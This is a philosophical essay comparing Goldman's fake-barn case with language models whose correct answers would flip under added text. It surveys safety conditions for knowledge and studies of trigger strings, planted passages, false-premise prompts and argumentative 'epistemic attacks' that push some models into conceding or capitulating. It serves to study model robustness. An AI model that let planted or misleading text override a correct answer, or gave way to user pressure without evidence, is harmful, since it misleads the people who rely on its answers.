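# Do Adversarial Prompts Defeat a Language Model's Knowledge? The Fake-Barn Comparison

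## The fake-barn case and the question about language models

The fake-barn case is a thought experiment in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. A man looks at a real barn in good light and correctly believes that it is a barn. The fields around him are full of barn façades that he could not tell from real barns. Many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn, because he could so easily have been wrong. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can seem to be in a similar position. It answers a question correctly, but would have answered wrongly if some other piece of text had accompanied the question. Does that possibility stop the model from knowing the answer?

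### From Gettier to the barns

The barn case belongs to an argument about what turns a true belief into knowledge. On one view, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Philosophers often treat this analysis as age-old, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, its critics were the first to spell it out, in the twentieth century. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that these three conditions are not enough for knowledge. In one of his two examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true and justified,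 but it would be odd to say that he knew it.

Smith's reasoning relies on a falsehood, that Jones will get the job. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, described a case without that flaw. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming things as they come into view, including a barn. His eyesight is excellent, the barn is in full view, and the traffic is light enough for him to look properly. Most people would say he knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that, unknown to Henry, the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché barn façades, which have no back walls or interiors but look so real that travellers always take them for barns. Henry has not come across one yet, and the barn he sees is real. But if a façade had stood there instead, he would still have called it a barn. Goldman wrote that, once told this, we would be "strongly inclined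 to withdraw the claim that Henry knows".

Later writers credit the example to the philosopher Carl Ginet, whom Goldman's paper does not name, but the analysis built on it is Goldman's. *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing* (García Rodríguez, 2018) reports that perhaps most epistemologists share the verdict, though *The Real Guide to Fake Barns* (Gendler and Hawthorne, 2005) questioned whether the concept of knowledge ever gave a stable answer in this case.

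The verdict is puzzling because nothing about Henry differs between the two versions. He has the same evidence and the same eyesight, and in both the barn itself causes his belief. The three-part analysis therefore has to give the same answer in both versions, and so does the causal theory of knowledge that Goldman had defended in 1967. Goldman now proposed that knowing is a kind of telling apart. Henry knows that the object is a barn only if he can distinguish the actual situation from every *relevant* situation in which it is something else. The possibility that he is looking at a fake also existed in the district without façades, but the façades make it relevant. Goldman went on to ask what we should say if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone. He did not settle whether such questions have one correct answer, and much of the puzzle about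 language models depends on whether they do.

Goldman also limited which mistakes count. On his account, an alternative spoils perceptual knowledge only if it would have produced the same belief through the same appearance, or through one that differs only in ways that didn't matter to the belief. A barn façade meets this condition, but some things a person would misidentify do not. For example, Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog. He surely still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would not have looked to him the way the dachshund does.

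### Two kinds of luck

Bertrand Russell gave an older example of a lucky truth, the stopped clock. In the version in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023), the clock reads 8:14, and someone who glances at it believes that it is 8:14, which happens to be right. The belief is reasonable because clocks are generally reliable, but it is true by coincidence, since the position of this clock's hands doesn't depend on the time. This is called *intervening luck* because luck comes between the method (reading a clock) and the truth.

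Henry, by contrast, forms his belief in the normal way. He looks at a real barn, and his eyes work. His luck lies in his surroundings, because he happened to look at one of the real barns when he could easily have looked at a fake. This is called *environmental luck*. If the same barn stood in a district without fakes, and nothing about Henry changed, there would be no objection to saying that he knows it is a barn. Moving the stopped clock to another town would not remove the objection in that case.

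Duncan Pritchard drew this distinction, which matters here because the two kinds of luck may not undermine knowledge equally. Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, finds intervening luck in Gettier's stories and environmental luck in Goldman's, and disputes that environmental luck undermines knowledge as intervening luck does. Anyone who argues from the fake-barn case to a language model therefore needs to know which kind of luck the model has.

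### Close and remote errors

Many philosophers now explain both kinds of case with a single condition, *safety*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how it was formed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Pritchard as the leading defenders of the view that knowledge requires safety. They define safety in different ways, and whether a possible mistake about Sydney counts against a belief about Canberra can depend on the definition.

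Philosophers explain the key word, "easily", in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. A world is close if things could easily have been that way, and remote if much would have had to change. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, gives an everyday example. A man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and, a few minutes later, believes without checking that it is in the basement. If the chute is in good order, a lot would have had to be different for the bag to get stuck (a workman would have had to damage the chute, say), so the worlds where he is wrong are remote and he knows where his rubbish is. Now suppose the chute has a snag that the bag only just slid past. He has the same grounds for his belief and the bag is still in the basement, but he could very easily have been wrong, and we are no longer inclined to say that he knows.

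Pritchard distinguishes how close a possibility is from how likely it is. Suppose a woman works out from the odds that her lottery ticket must have lost, and it has. On his account, she doesn't know that it lost, even though her chance of being wrong was minute, because very little would have had to change for it to win. She could have known by reading the result in a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint may well be more probable than a jackpot. Vandenburgh ties closeness more tightly to likelihood. For a machine-learning model, he finds it plausible to count a possibility as close if its probability is above some threshold. If that threshold were higher than the odds of a jackpot, the lottery belief would count as safe, which is the result Pritchard wants to avoid. So how often an error happens and how easily it could have happened this time may need separate answers, and a low rate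 of attacks on a language model will not settle for everyone whether adversarial prompts defeat its knowledge.

### The Canberra example

Machine-learning systems make odd mistakes under odd conditions, and people can cause these mistakes deliberately. Vandenburgh cites work in which changing one pixel of an image changed how a classifier labelled it. For a language model, an *adversarial input* is text that someone makes or chooses to turn the model's correct answer into a wrong one, and the resulting change is an *answer flip*.

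Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it correctly answers "Canberra", but adding certain text to the question would have made it answer "Sydney". The text might be a string of gibberish, a confident false statement about Australian history, or a passage on a web page that the model consults. Nobody added it, so the model received only the plain question.

The model in the example works properly. It learned from many texts in which Canberra is Australia's capital, and it answers "Paris" when asked about France. A broken model that answered "Canberra" to every question about a capital city would be right about Australia only in the way the stopped clock is right at 8:14. Nothing interfered with the working model's method, so if its correct answer is lucky, the luck must come from nearby adversarial text that could have entered the prompt but didn't. This makes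 the fake-barn case the natural comparison.

The comparison is not perfect. Henry's façades stand by the road, a few minutes' drive away, whereas the flipping text may be only a possible string of characters that nobody has ever written down. That makes it more like Goldman's façades in Sweden, or even more remote. A façade also looks exactly like a barn to Henry, but a question with extra text is a different input from the question alone, and the model must somehow process the two differently or its answer would not change. In this respect the flipping text resembles Oscar's wolf more than a façade. A defender of the comparison can reply that the gibberish has no bearing on Australia, and that anything that really knew the capital would have ignored it. Goldman was also writing about perception, so his test may need adjustment before it applies to questions and answers.

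Two verdicts seem possible. The first is that the mere existence of the flipping text *defeats* the model's knowledge, meaning it stops a true belief from being knowledge. On this view, adding a few words is a small change, and the model's way of answering would have led it to a falsehood after that change. It does not matter that nobody made the change. This verdict is severe because it would mean that no model knows any answer that some text could flip, no matter who is using the model or for what.

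On the second verdict, the flipping text belongs to a remote world and need not count against safety. For the model to have answered "Sydney", someone would have had to want a wrong answer, find the right text, and get it into this conversation, and in ordinary use that was not close to happening. This result is milder, but it oddly implies that the same unaltered model could know the capital of Australia in a quiet office and fail to know it on a service where attackers slip such text into many of the conversations. But the barn case is similar, since Henry's eyes are the same in both districts.

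Much of the disagreement depends on what one measures. The distance from "Canberra" to "Sydney" may be tiny when counted in characters but very large when counted in events, meaning what people would have had to do. Vandenburgh warns against inferring the distance in events from the distance in characters, since two inputs can be close as data while the situations that produced them are far apart. For some uses of a model, though, the distance in events is plainly not large.

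### The assumption about belief

Both verdicts assume that the model has a belief about Australia, since knowledge requires belief. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI does not understand the language it produces and so cannot believe what it presents as true. He considers it closer in this respect to a thermometer than to a liar, but notes that some researchers disagree. Goldman classed it as an extended use of the word to say that a door with an electric eye "knows" someone is coming, though he found it tempting to say so because the door reliably distinguishes something from nothing. His example therefore gives limited support to the claim that a language model literally knows something.

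The working assumption is that a model's answer can be treated as a belief if it is stable, meaning that the model repeats it when the question is reworded in ordinary ways. Nothing so far argues for this assumption, so the question is conditional: if such answers are beliefs, does the existence of text that would flip them keep the true ones from being knowledge? Someone who rejects the assumption can still ask a related question about the person who reads "Canberra" on the screen and believes it.

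Philosophers have mostly taken up that neighbouring question. The closest published discussions appear to be Vandenburgh's and Pritchard's, and both are about what users can know by relying on a machine. Vandenburgh writes about machine learning in general and draws his examples largely from images, such as a Covid detector that responds partly to the empty space above a patient's shoulders. He discusses Goldman's barns directly and holds that worlds with an attacker in them are normally far away. Pritchard's 2026 paper reaches a much less favourable conclusion about generative AI, that its answers are unsafe even where they are generally reliable. He bases this mainly on hallucinations, the fabrications that such systems produce without an attacker. He comes closest to discussing adversarial inputs in a passage on pairs of images that look identical to people but that the machine describes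 very differently. Neither philosopher discusses adversarial suffixes, the strings that an attacker appends to a language model's prompt, and Vandenburgh adds that generative language models may need new robustness techniques of their own.

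## Decide whose belief is judged and what method produced it

Philosophers who agree that knowledge requires safety can still disagree about the Canberra example, because they define safety in two ways. On one definition, text that would have made the model answer "Sydney" can never count against its answer "Canberra", however easily someone might have added it. On the other, such text can count against it, but only if the model would still have used the same method. The verdict may also change if we judge the belief of the person who reads the answer rather than the model's.

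### Two definitions of safety

Sosa's definition, from 1999, is a conditional: if S were to believe p, p would be true. Here S is whoever holds the belief and p is what S believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Sosa's reading, this holds only if p is true in every close world where S believes it by the same method. Pritchard's earlier definition is a little more lenient. He requires p to be true in all the very close worlds where S forms the belief in the same way, but only in most of the worlds slightly further away. Leaving that leniency aside, the two definitions come to this:

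> In every close world where S believes p by method M, p is true.

This is *proposition-based safety*. It mentions a method because of cases like this one from Robert Nozick. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She surely knows that he is well, even though she could easily have believed it falsely. The world where the family lies to her doesn't count against the safety of her belief, because there she relies on their word, not her eyesight.

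In the Canberra example, p is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The test considers only the close worlds where the model still believes p, and p is true in all of them, since countries do not easily change their capitals. In the flipped world, the model answers "Sydney". It has a false belief there, but in a different proposition, so that world is excluded from the test. The model's actual belief therefore counts as safe, and it would even if attackers had slipped flipping text into every other conversation that day.

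This is too easy, and the same thing can happen with the barns. If Henry believes "there is a barn over there", he could easily have believed it falsely by looking at a façade. But if he believes "that is a barn" about the particular building in front of him, his belief is safe, because that building could not easily have been anything else. It would be odd if Henry could gain knowledge by rewording his thought.

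The alternative is to keep the question fixed and let the answer vary:

> In every close world where S uses method M to answer question Q, the answer S reaches is true.

This is *method-based safety*, the only kind of safety that can count a flipped answer against the model's belief. If Q is "What is the capital of Australia?", the model's answer in the flipped world is "Sydney", which is false. So the model's belief is unsafe if that world is close and the model uses the same method in it.

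Williamson's formula, that one "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case", doesn't mention any particular proposition, so it allows this reading. Pritchard moved towards it too. Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, quotes a 2009 article in which Pritchard proposes to consider whatever belief the process yields, not only the proposition the person actually believes. Williamson's version is hard to use as an independent test, however. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that which cases count as similar depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. To decide whether the flipped case is similar to the actual one, we would already need a view on whether the model knows the capital.

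### Answers that are true in every world

Arithmetic shows the difference between the definitions most clearly. Suppose a model correctly answers that 2 + 2 = 4, but some added text would have made it answer 5. Because 2 + 2 = 4 is true in every possible world, the model's answer trivially satisfies proposition-based safety, however many added texts would have changed it.

Philosophers call this the problem of necessary truths. In *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, Ball describes a mathematician who thinks that a coin is an oracle. She decides that Fermat's Last Theorem is true if and only if the next toss lands heads. The coin lands heads, so she believes the theorem. She doesn't know it, but her belief is safe because it could not have been false. Proposition-based safety therefore cannot explain what is wrong with her belief. As Ball points out, the example doesn't refute the claim that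 knowledge requires safety, since a condition can be necessary without being sufficient.

Williamson responded by counting false beliefs in related propositions as well. Ball finds this right but vague, and suggests that a proposition is related to p if it answers the same question. The mathematician's belief is then unsafe, as it should be, because the coin could easily have landed tails and left her with a false belief about whether the theorem is true. The model's belief is also unsafe, because it could easily have answered 5.

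The question that counts still has to be specified. Ball discusses a case by Roland and Cogburn in which Sam has a broken calculator that reports every number as prime. He picks a number at random that happens to be prime, and he believes the calculator. He could not easily have reached a false answer about whether that number is prime, because the calculator never gives a negative result. Ball's bolder suggestion is to use the question the belief most obviously answers. If that is "Which numbers are prime?", Sam could easily have reached a false answer. Ball admits that this leaves the choice of question somewhat vague.

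This is easier with a language model in one respect, because the user has typed the question. But the broken model that answers "Canberra" for every country is much like Sam's calculator. It would pass a test confined to Australia and fail only if we widened the question to capitals in general. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* takes a related difficulty further, arguing that Pritchard's safety condition still has trouble with necessary truths and that his extra requirement of cognitive ability doesn't help. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete definition of knowledge, but it matters less for judging answer flips, where safety only has to be a necessary condition for knowledge and some other condition can deal with broken calculators.

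We could avoid choosing a question by counting every false belief that the method would produce, whatever its subject. Grundmann prefers this wide version. He imagines a woman who believes whatever she reads on a card drawn at random from a drum. The mathematical cards are all true and the others are all false. If she draws a mathematical card, her belief is only luckily true, but a test confined to similar beliefs would miss this. The wide version also has a problem, which Grundmann concedes in a note. Suppose you see a cup on a table where someone might easily have left a fake spoon. The spoon would have fooled you, so on the wide version you don't know that there is a cup.

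That would be a serious problem for language models. If a chatbot could easily have invented a book title in reply to some other request, its answer about Australia would be unsafe, and adversarial inputs would make little difference. It is better to keep the question fixed and accept that safety doesn't rule out every kind of bad luck.

### What counts as the same method

Every belief comes from a process that one can describe narrowly or broadly, and epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing a description the generality problem. A language model's process has at least three possible descriptions. Two of them refer to the *context*, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the model has fetched.

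| Description of the method | Does the model still use it when someone adds the flipping text? | Result for "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Answering this exact text | No | Safe, however likely the added text was |
| Answering the question together with whatever else stands in the context | Yes | Unsafe if flipping text could easily have been there |
| Answering any input at all | Yes | Unsafe if any possible text flips the answer, provided that remote inputs count too |

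The exact-text description is the most favourable to the model, and a critic will say that its defenders made it to order. The charge is fair. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same text. Then "answering this exact text" can have only one result, the one that actually occurred. If that answer is true, and the fact is not one that could easily have been different, the belief is bound to be safe. The broken model's "Canberra" passes as well. So does any wild guess that happens to be right, as long as the model would make the same guess again. A test of this kind tells us nothing beyond whether the answer was true. (Chatbots often choose their words partly at random, so the same text might sometimes produce "Sydney". That would make the belief unsafe even on the exact-text description, but it has nothing to do with adversarial inputs.)

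Grundmann discusses a clock that keeps proper time for only one minute a day. Someone happens to look at it during that minute. The method never fails if we describe it as "reading this clock during its good minute". Grundmann rejects this description because nothing supports it. He identifies the method by the normal cause of such beliefs, the function of the process, and what the believer intends to rely on. People who look at a clock intend to rely on one that works all day, and this one doesn't.

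The exact-text description does badly by the same standards. Developers train language models on a wide variety of text and intend them to answer a question in many settings. A user who asks for the capital of Australia doesn't intend to rely on the exact wording, and would expect the same answer after adding "please". The only reason to single out the exact text is that it produced the right answer.

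A defender can reply that added text does change the process, since a language model computes its answer from the whole context. The grandmother's case also shows that a change of process can make a mistake irrelevant. Suppose the text that flips the answer is a false passage on a web page. A model that answers from its training is doing something different from one that repeats a page it has just fetched, much as the grandmother does something different when she relies on her family's word. We can draw this distinction without knowing which answer is true, and it also applies when the page is correct. So if a model answered without consulting anything, it is reasonable to say that it would be using another method in the worlds where it reads a bad page. This defence isn't available if the model always consults the web before answering.

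The reply is much weaker for gibberish. Gibberish gives the model no new source of information about Australia. It changes the computation, but so does adding a greeting or misspelling "capital", and nobody would call those new methods. If every change in the computation counted as a new method, we would be back to the exact-text description. The defender would have a better case if researchers found that gibberish switched off whatever process the model normally uses to recall capitals, since that would be a difference in kind. Otherwise, the main reason to treat gibberish as special is that it led to a wrong answer.

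Describing the method as "answering any input at all" has the opposite fault. Safety concerns only what could easily have happened. If we keep to that and hold the question fixed, this description gives the same results as the whole-context one, because both require us to ask which inputs could easily have arrived. It is stricter only if we also count inputs that could not easily have arrived. Counting them drops "easily" from the definition of safety, so the added strictness doesn't come from the choice of method.

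This leaves the whole-context description, but we can soften it. Grundmann thinks a method can include conditions outside the believer, such as the lighting. He uses this to answer Sosa's example of Kyle, who sees a red surface in white light. A jokester controls the display and could just as easily have shown him a white surface in red light. Sosa holds that Kyle knows the surface is red although his belief is unsafe. Grundmann replies that Kyle's method is seeing in normal light, so his belief is safe if we hold the light fixed.

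Someone could treat the absence of hostile text as a similar normal condition. The model's method would then be "answering in a benign context", where neither the user nor any source the model reads is trying to mislead it. Its answer would be safe even on a service full of attackers, as long as none of them happened to reach this conversation. Grundmann's view gives this some support. He doesn't let Henry's defenders hold fixed that Henry is looking at a real barn, because that is the fact Henry's belief is about. The model's belief is about Australia, not its prompt, so flipping text seems more like the red light than like a façade.

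But Grundmann also insists that we cannot hold parts of the environment fixed arbitrarily, and the motivation for holding the absence of attacks fixed is doubtful. If a chatbot reads email from strangers, hostile text is a normal part of its environment. Developers now train chatbots to resist such text, so it is hard to maintain that they are designed only for its absence. In a private office, a benign context may well be normal, but attacks there are probably remote possibilities anyway, so holding their absence fixed changes nothing. The softened description therefore makes a difference mainly where it is hardest to justify. Other philosophers are also less confident than Grundmann that one can separate conditions from objects. He notes that Sosa seems to see no relevant difference between Kyle's case and Henry's, and that Bogardus and Marxen raised severe objections to Broncano-Berrocal's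 earlier attempt to state a general rule for external methods.

The best candidate for the method is therefore answering the same question from the whole context, except where added text gives the model a really different source for its answer. If the method is described this way, the possibility that added text would change the model's answer counts against its knowing "Canberra" only if that text could easily have been in the context.

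### The model and its user

In both formulas, S can be the model or the user who reads "Canberra" on the screen and believes it. The two may get different verdicts, so an argument about the user may need changes before it applies to the model.

Vandenburgh applies a proposition-based condition to the user. He asks whether the algorithm's output is true in the close worlds where the algorithm gives that same output. This test excludes worlds where the output flips from "Canberra" to "Sydney". He worries that an attacker could alter the input so that the algorithm produces the *same* output falsely. Suppose a hospital's model correctly labels an x-ray "Covid". If someone could easily have doctored a healthy patient's x-ray to get the same label, then the doctor who believes the label could easily have been wrong. This is a real danger where a model has only a few possible outputs. But no doctored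 prompt could make a user believe "Canberra" falsely, because Canberra is the capital whatever the prompt contains.

Applying Vandenburgh's argument to the model's own knowledge requires adding the premise that the model believes its answers and replacing his proposition-based condition with a method-based one. Neither change affects his claim that worlds with attackers are normally remote, because it is about how remote those worlds are, not what the model outputs in them.

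The method-based condition also applies to the user. If she believes whatever the chatbot displays, she would have believed "Sydney" in the flipped world. Her belief is unsafe if that world is close, even if the chatbot believes nothing.

Pritchard makes one argument about safety and a separate one about the kind of trust we place in people. In the second, he argues that an informant deserves this trust only if she believes what she tells us, and that generative AI cannot deserve it because it has no beliefs. He illustrates the condition with Jennifer Lackey's case of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. Pritchard writes that her pupils can and should rely on what she teaches, but that they would feel betrayed to learn she didn't believe it. So even if he is right that models have no beliefs, it doesn't follow that nobody can learn anything from them.

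In his argument about safety, he treats the chatbot as a device, like a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly fails on every jump. He thinks that generative AI will easily produce falsehoods because it generates text regardless of whether the text is true. Someone who believes a statement only because a chatbot produced it therefore doesn't know it.

As it stands, this argument doesn't carry over to the model. To apply it, we would need the premise that the model has beliefs, which Pritchard rejects, and evidence about the particular question. Pritchard judges generative AI as a source in general, but a chatbot that invents references may answer questions about capital cities very consistently. If we consider only the question about Australia's capital, the invented references don't show that the chatbot could easily have answered it wrongly.

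The user may also know the answer when the model doesn't, or the model may know it when the user doesn't. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support. A user who checks the answer in an atlas knows that Canberra is the capital, whether or not the model does. Conversely, suppose that the model does know, but the user picked it at random from ten identical-looking chatbots, and the other nine make up their answers. The model is in no worse a position than before, but the user is now in the same position as Henry, who happened to look at the one real barn among the fakes.

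### What it would take for a model to know

To judge the model itself, we need an account of what it believes. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) give a basic definition on which a model believes a proposition if the model assigns it high confidence compared with the alternatives. Given the plain question, our model believes that Canberra is the capital if it is much more confident in "Canberra" than in "Sydney" or "Melbourne". They also define a stricter kind of belief, which requires the model to believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it.

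Fierro and colleagues then adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The definitions identify knowledge with a strict form of true belief, true belief that has a justification, whatever is in the model's "knowledge bank", true belief that the model reaches only because it aims at truth, or belief that leads to correct predictions on relevant matters. The choice of definition can change whether a model counts as knowing something. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Under the strict definition, this contradiction means the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under the predictive definition, because it is usually right to expect that a mammal doesn't lay eggs, and under the definition that requires justification,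 because it could explain the classification step by step.

None of the five definitions includes a condition about close worlds, so a model could satisfy one of them and still have an unsafe belief. A philosopher who thinks knowledge requires safety would have to add that condition.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed philosophers and computer scientists. Of the 105 respondents, about half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54 per cent of the philosophers answered no and 11 per cent yes, while 31 per cent of the computer scientists answered no and 34 per cent yes. More respondents accepted that language models could know things in theory, including 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists. These are opinions from 2024 about the models of that time, and the survey didn't ask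 about adversarial inputs. But they show that the assumption that models have beliefs is controversial, especially among philosophers, though few respondents in either group denied that non-human things can know.

The assumption can also work in the model's favour. So far, a model's answer has counted as a belief if the model repeats it when someone rewords the question in ordinary ways, and the same standard should apply to "Sydney". Suppose a string of gibberish makes the model answer "Sydney" for only one exact wording of the question, and the model answers "Canberra" for any other wording. Then "Sydney" was a false answer but not a false belief. Losing a belief in a close world doesn't make the actual belief unsafe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who sees a car coming and safely believes that it is coming, even though she could easily have been looking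 at a squirrel instead and had no belief about the car.

A defender of the model could use this to set aside the most fragile flips, but it would not help a user who believes whatever appears on the screen. One can test whether a flip is fragile in this way by keeping the text that caused it, rewording the question, and checking whether the model still answers "Sydney".

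## Sort the inputs by how they change the answer

Text that makes the model stop answering "Canberra" may count against its original answer, depending partly on whether the text gives the model a new source for its answer. A forged web page does this, but gibberish doesn't. Adversarial inputs fall into three kinds that differ in this respect.

A *trigger string* is any added text that has no bearing on the question, such as gibberish or even a readable sentence about cats. A *misleading prompt* uses false claims, apparent reasons or pressure, and usually comes from the user. A *planted passage* is false text that someone has put where the model will retrieve it as a source.

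### Trigger strings

A trigger string changes a model's answer without providing a reason to change it, so the nearest human case is a drug. Suppose a geography teacher would name Sydney as Australia's capital if someone put a certain sedative in her tea. While sober, she surely still knows that the capital is Canberra. Even if half the cups in the staff room contained the sedative, it would be natural to say that she knows the capital and is lucky not to have been drugged. If that is right, a person can know something even when she could easily have got it wrong. In this case, that may be because the drug would have stopped the teacher from using her normal method at all.

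The comparison is imperfect. A sedated teacher would be confused about everything, whereas a model may still write fluently after a trigger string but get the capital wrong. It is less clear what to say about a teacher who narrowly avoided a drug that would have changed one answer and left the rest of her mind intact. A trigger string also reaches the model as text, by the same route as the question. In that respect it is more like misleading lighting than a drug, and a defender could treat its absence as a normal condition, as Grundmann does with the lighting in Kyle's case.

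Optimised gibberish is known mainly from attacks on refusal training, which teaches models to turn down harmful requests. Those attacks do not aim at wrong answers to factual questions. The best-known evidence on wrong answers comes from adding readable sentences to mathematics problems. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, had one language model rewrite problems, up to 20 times each, until another model, DeepSeek V3, got them wrong. This worked on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved. Of the successful rewrites, 114 also fooled DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step before it answers. The researchers then checked these by hand. Only about 60 per cent still meant the same as the original problem, and in about 80 per cent of those the model's answer really was wrong, so roughly half of the apparent failures were genuine.

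The researchers chose three sentences from the successful attacks that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20 per cent of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They added these to 225 problems and ran each problem several times with and without them. R1's error rate was 1.5 per cent on the plain problems and 4.5 per cent when an error with any of the three sentences counted. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8.0 per cent, 2.83 times its normal rate.

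These combined figures probably overstate the effect, because three sentences give a model three chances to fail. If errors fell at random, a model that errs on 1.5 per cent of attempts would make at least one error in three attempts about 4.4 per cent of the time, even with nothing added to the problem. For the smaller model, the figure is 8.2 per cent. Real errors cluster on hard problems, which would lower both figures, and the averaging may have allowed for some of this. The results for single sentences are more reliable. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. If the paper lists its results in the same order as its examples, the sentence about cats had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter. The abstract, however, claims that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

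Larger amounts of irrelevant text do more damage. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same problems with and without a randomly chosen document. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.7 to 81.3 per cent and that of a later version of DeepSeek R1 from 76.0 to 69.8. The competition sets only 30 problems a year, so each drop is about two problems. Nobody designed these documents to mislead, so they are poor evidence about attackers, but a model can also encounter such text when nobody is attacking it.

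### When irrelevant text becomes a premise

Rajeev and colleagues' examples show that added text can change an answer in two different ways. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and earns back the opening cost in ten months. Her monthly revenue must be $4,000, which covers $1,500 in expenses and $2,500 of the opening cost. With the savings advice added, the model answered $4,625. That is exactly the revenue Kim would need if she had to save a fifth of what remained after expenses. She would have $3,125 after expenses, save $625, and put $2,500 towards the opening cost. The model seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem.

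Another problem is to find the probability of at least ten heads in twelve tosses of a coin, given that the first two land heads. The answer is 7/128. With the sentence about cats added, the model answered 7/32. You get 7/32 if you count the 56 favourable outcomes correctly but divide by 256 instead of 1,024. No fact about cats would lead to that answer, so if the sentence affected the model's answer, it disrupted the calculation.

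The remaining example appears to be a mistake in the paper, because the added question apparently turned a wrong answer into a right one. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. Rajeev and colleagues report that the question about 175 changed the answer from 171.43 to 160. But Bob does weigh 160 pounds, since Jim then weighs 40, and 160 minus 120 is 40, a quarter of Bob's weight.

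Kim's problem doesn't fit the drug comparison well, because the model used the added text as information, though it was wrong to. Later work suggests that models often do this, and that irrelevant text does the most harm when it looks usable. *DAGGER* (2026) reports tests on Bangla word problems with distracting details added. The most disruptive details were quantities of something related to the problem's subject, such as (to invent an example) the number of apples a neighbour has. The score of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent on one set of problems, and models trained for step-by-step reasoning lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points.

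*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that models answering questions about images also often cite an irrelevant detail as supporting evidence. They mention the detail much more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and models trained to reason mention it more than their base models do. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so these mentions don't prove that the detail caused the error. But they make it hard to argue that irrelevant text always acts like a sedative.

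We can test which has happened by changing what the added text says. If a model answers "Sydney" after a sentence that mentions Sydney, and "Melbourne" after the same sentence with Melbourne in it, the model is using the sentence as information, or at least copying from it. If it answers "Sydney" whichever city the sentence names, or even after a scrambled version, the sentence is more likely to be disrupting recall. A sentence the model uses as information is more plausibly a new source, and so a change of method, than one that disrupts recall.

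### Misleading prompts

A misleading prompt that makes a false claim resembles false testimony. If a trusted colleague told the geography teacher that Australia had just moved its capital to Sydney, she might reasonably believe him. Governments do move capitals, as Nigeria's did from Lagos to Abuja in 1991. A language model can learn of changes after its training ends only from text that people give it or that it retrieves. A model that no user could correct would therefore be worse in one respect, so changing its answer after false testimony doesn't by itself show that the original answer was badly founded. A model that changes its answer for anyone, whether or not they offer evidence, is more worrying.

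*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to confident falsehoods about health, finance and law. Each of its 400 prompts presented a false claim as common knowledge and then asked a question. Another model judged whether a reader of the reply would realise that the claim was false. On average, GPT-5 corrected the claim in 90.2 per cent of cases, and Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the six models, in 69.3 per cent. Some failures were empty or garbled replies. With the affected prompts removed, the models' averages ranged from 74.9 to 94.7 per cent.

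A reply can count as a failure even if it answers the question correctly, so GPT-5's failure rate of one in ten is not its rate of wrong answers. One prompt states that the first successful human organ transplant was a heart, then asks who performed the first successful heart transplant. A reply that only named Christiaan Barnard would answer the question correctly but fail because it didn't correct the false claim. Five of the six models failed on this prompt.

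Szelestey and colleagues also gave one model, Qwen3-30B, the questions with and without the false claims and checked the individual facts in its replies. The replies contained an average of 7.70 correct facts with the false claims and 7.65 without them. The effect varied by subject, but overall the false claims did little to reduce the accuracy of the rest of the answer. In the Canberra example, a user might write that Sydney is the capital and then ask when Australia became a federation. A model that answers "1901" without correcting the claim has been careless, but its answer doesn't show that it has lost its belief about the capital.

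Other prompts use arguments instead of false facts. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, call this *epistemic attack*. They wrote 90 prompts in which a user draws on a philosophical tradition to undermine a position, for example by arguing that no claim is ever warranted or that the model has no lasting self that could be committed to anything. They compared each reply with the model's reply to a plain version of the prompt. The share of replies that conceded at least something ranged from 23.3 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super 120B to 86.7 per cent for Ministral 8B. The share that fully capitulated ranged from 1.1 to 12.2 per cent.

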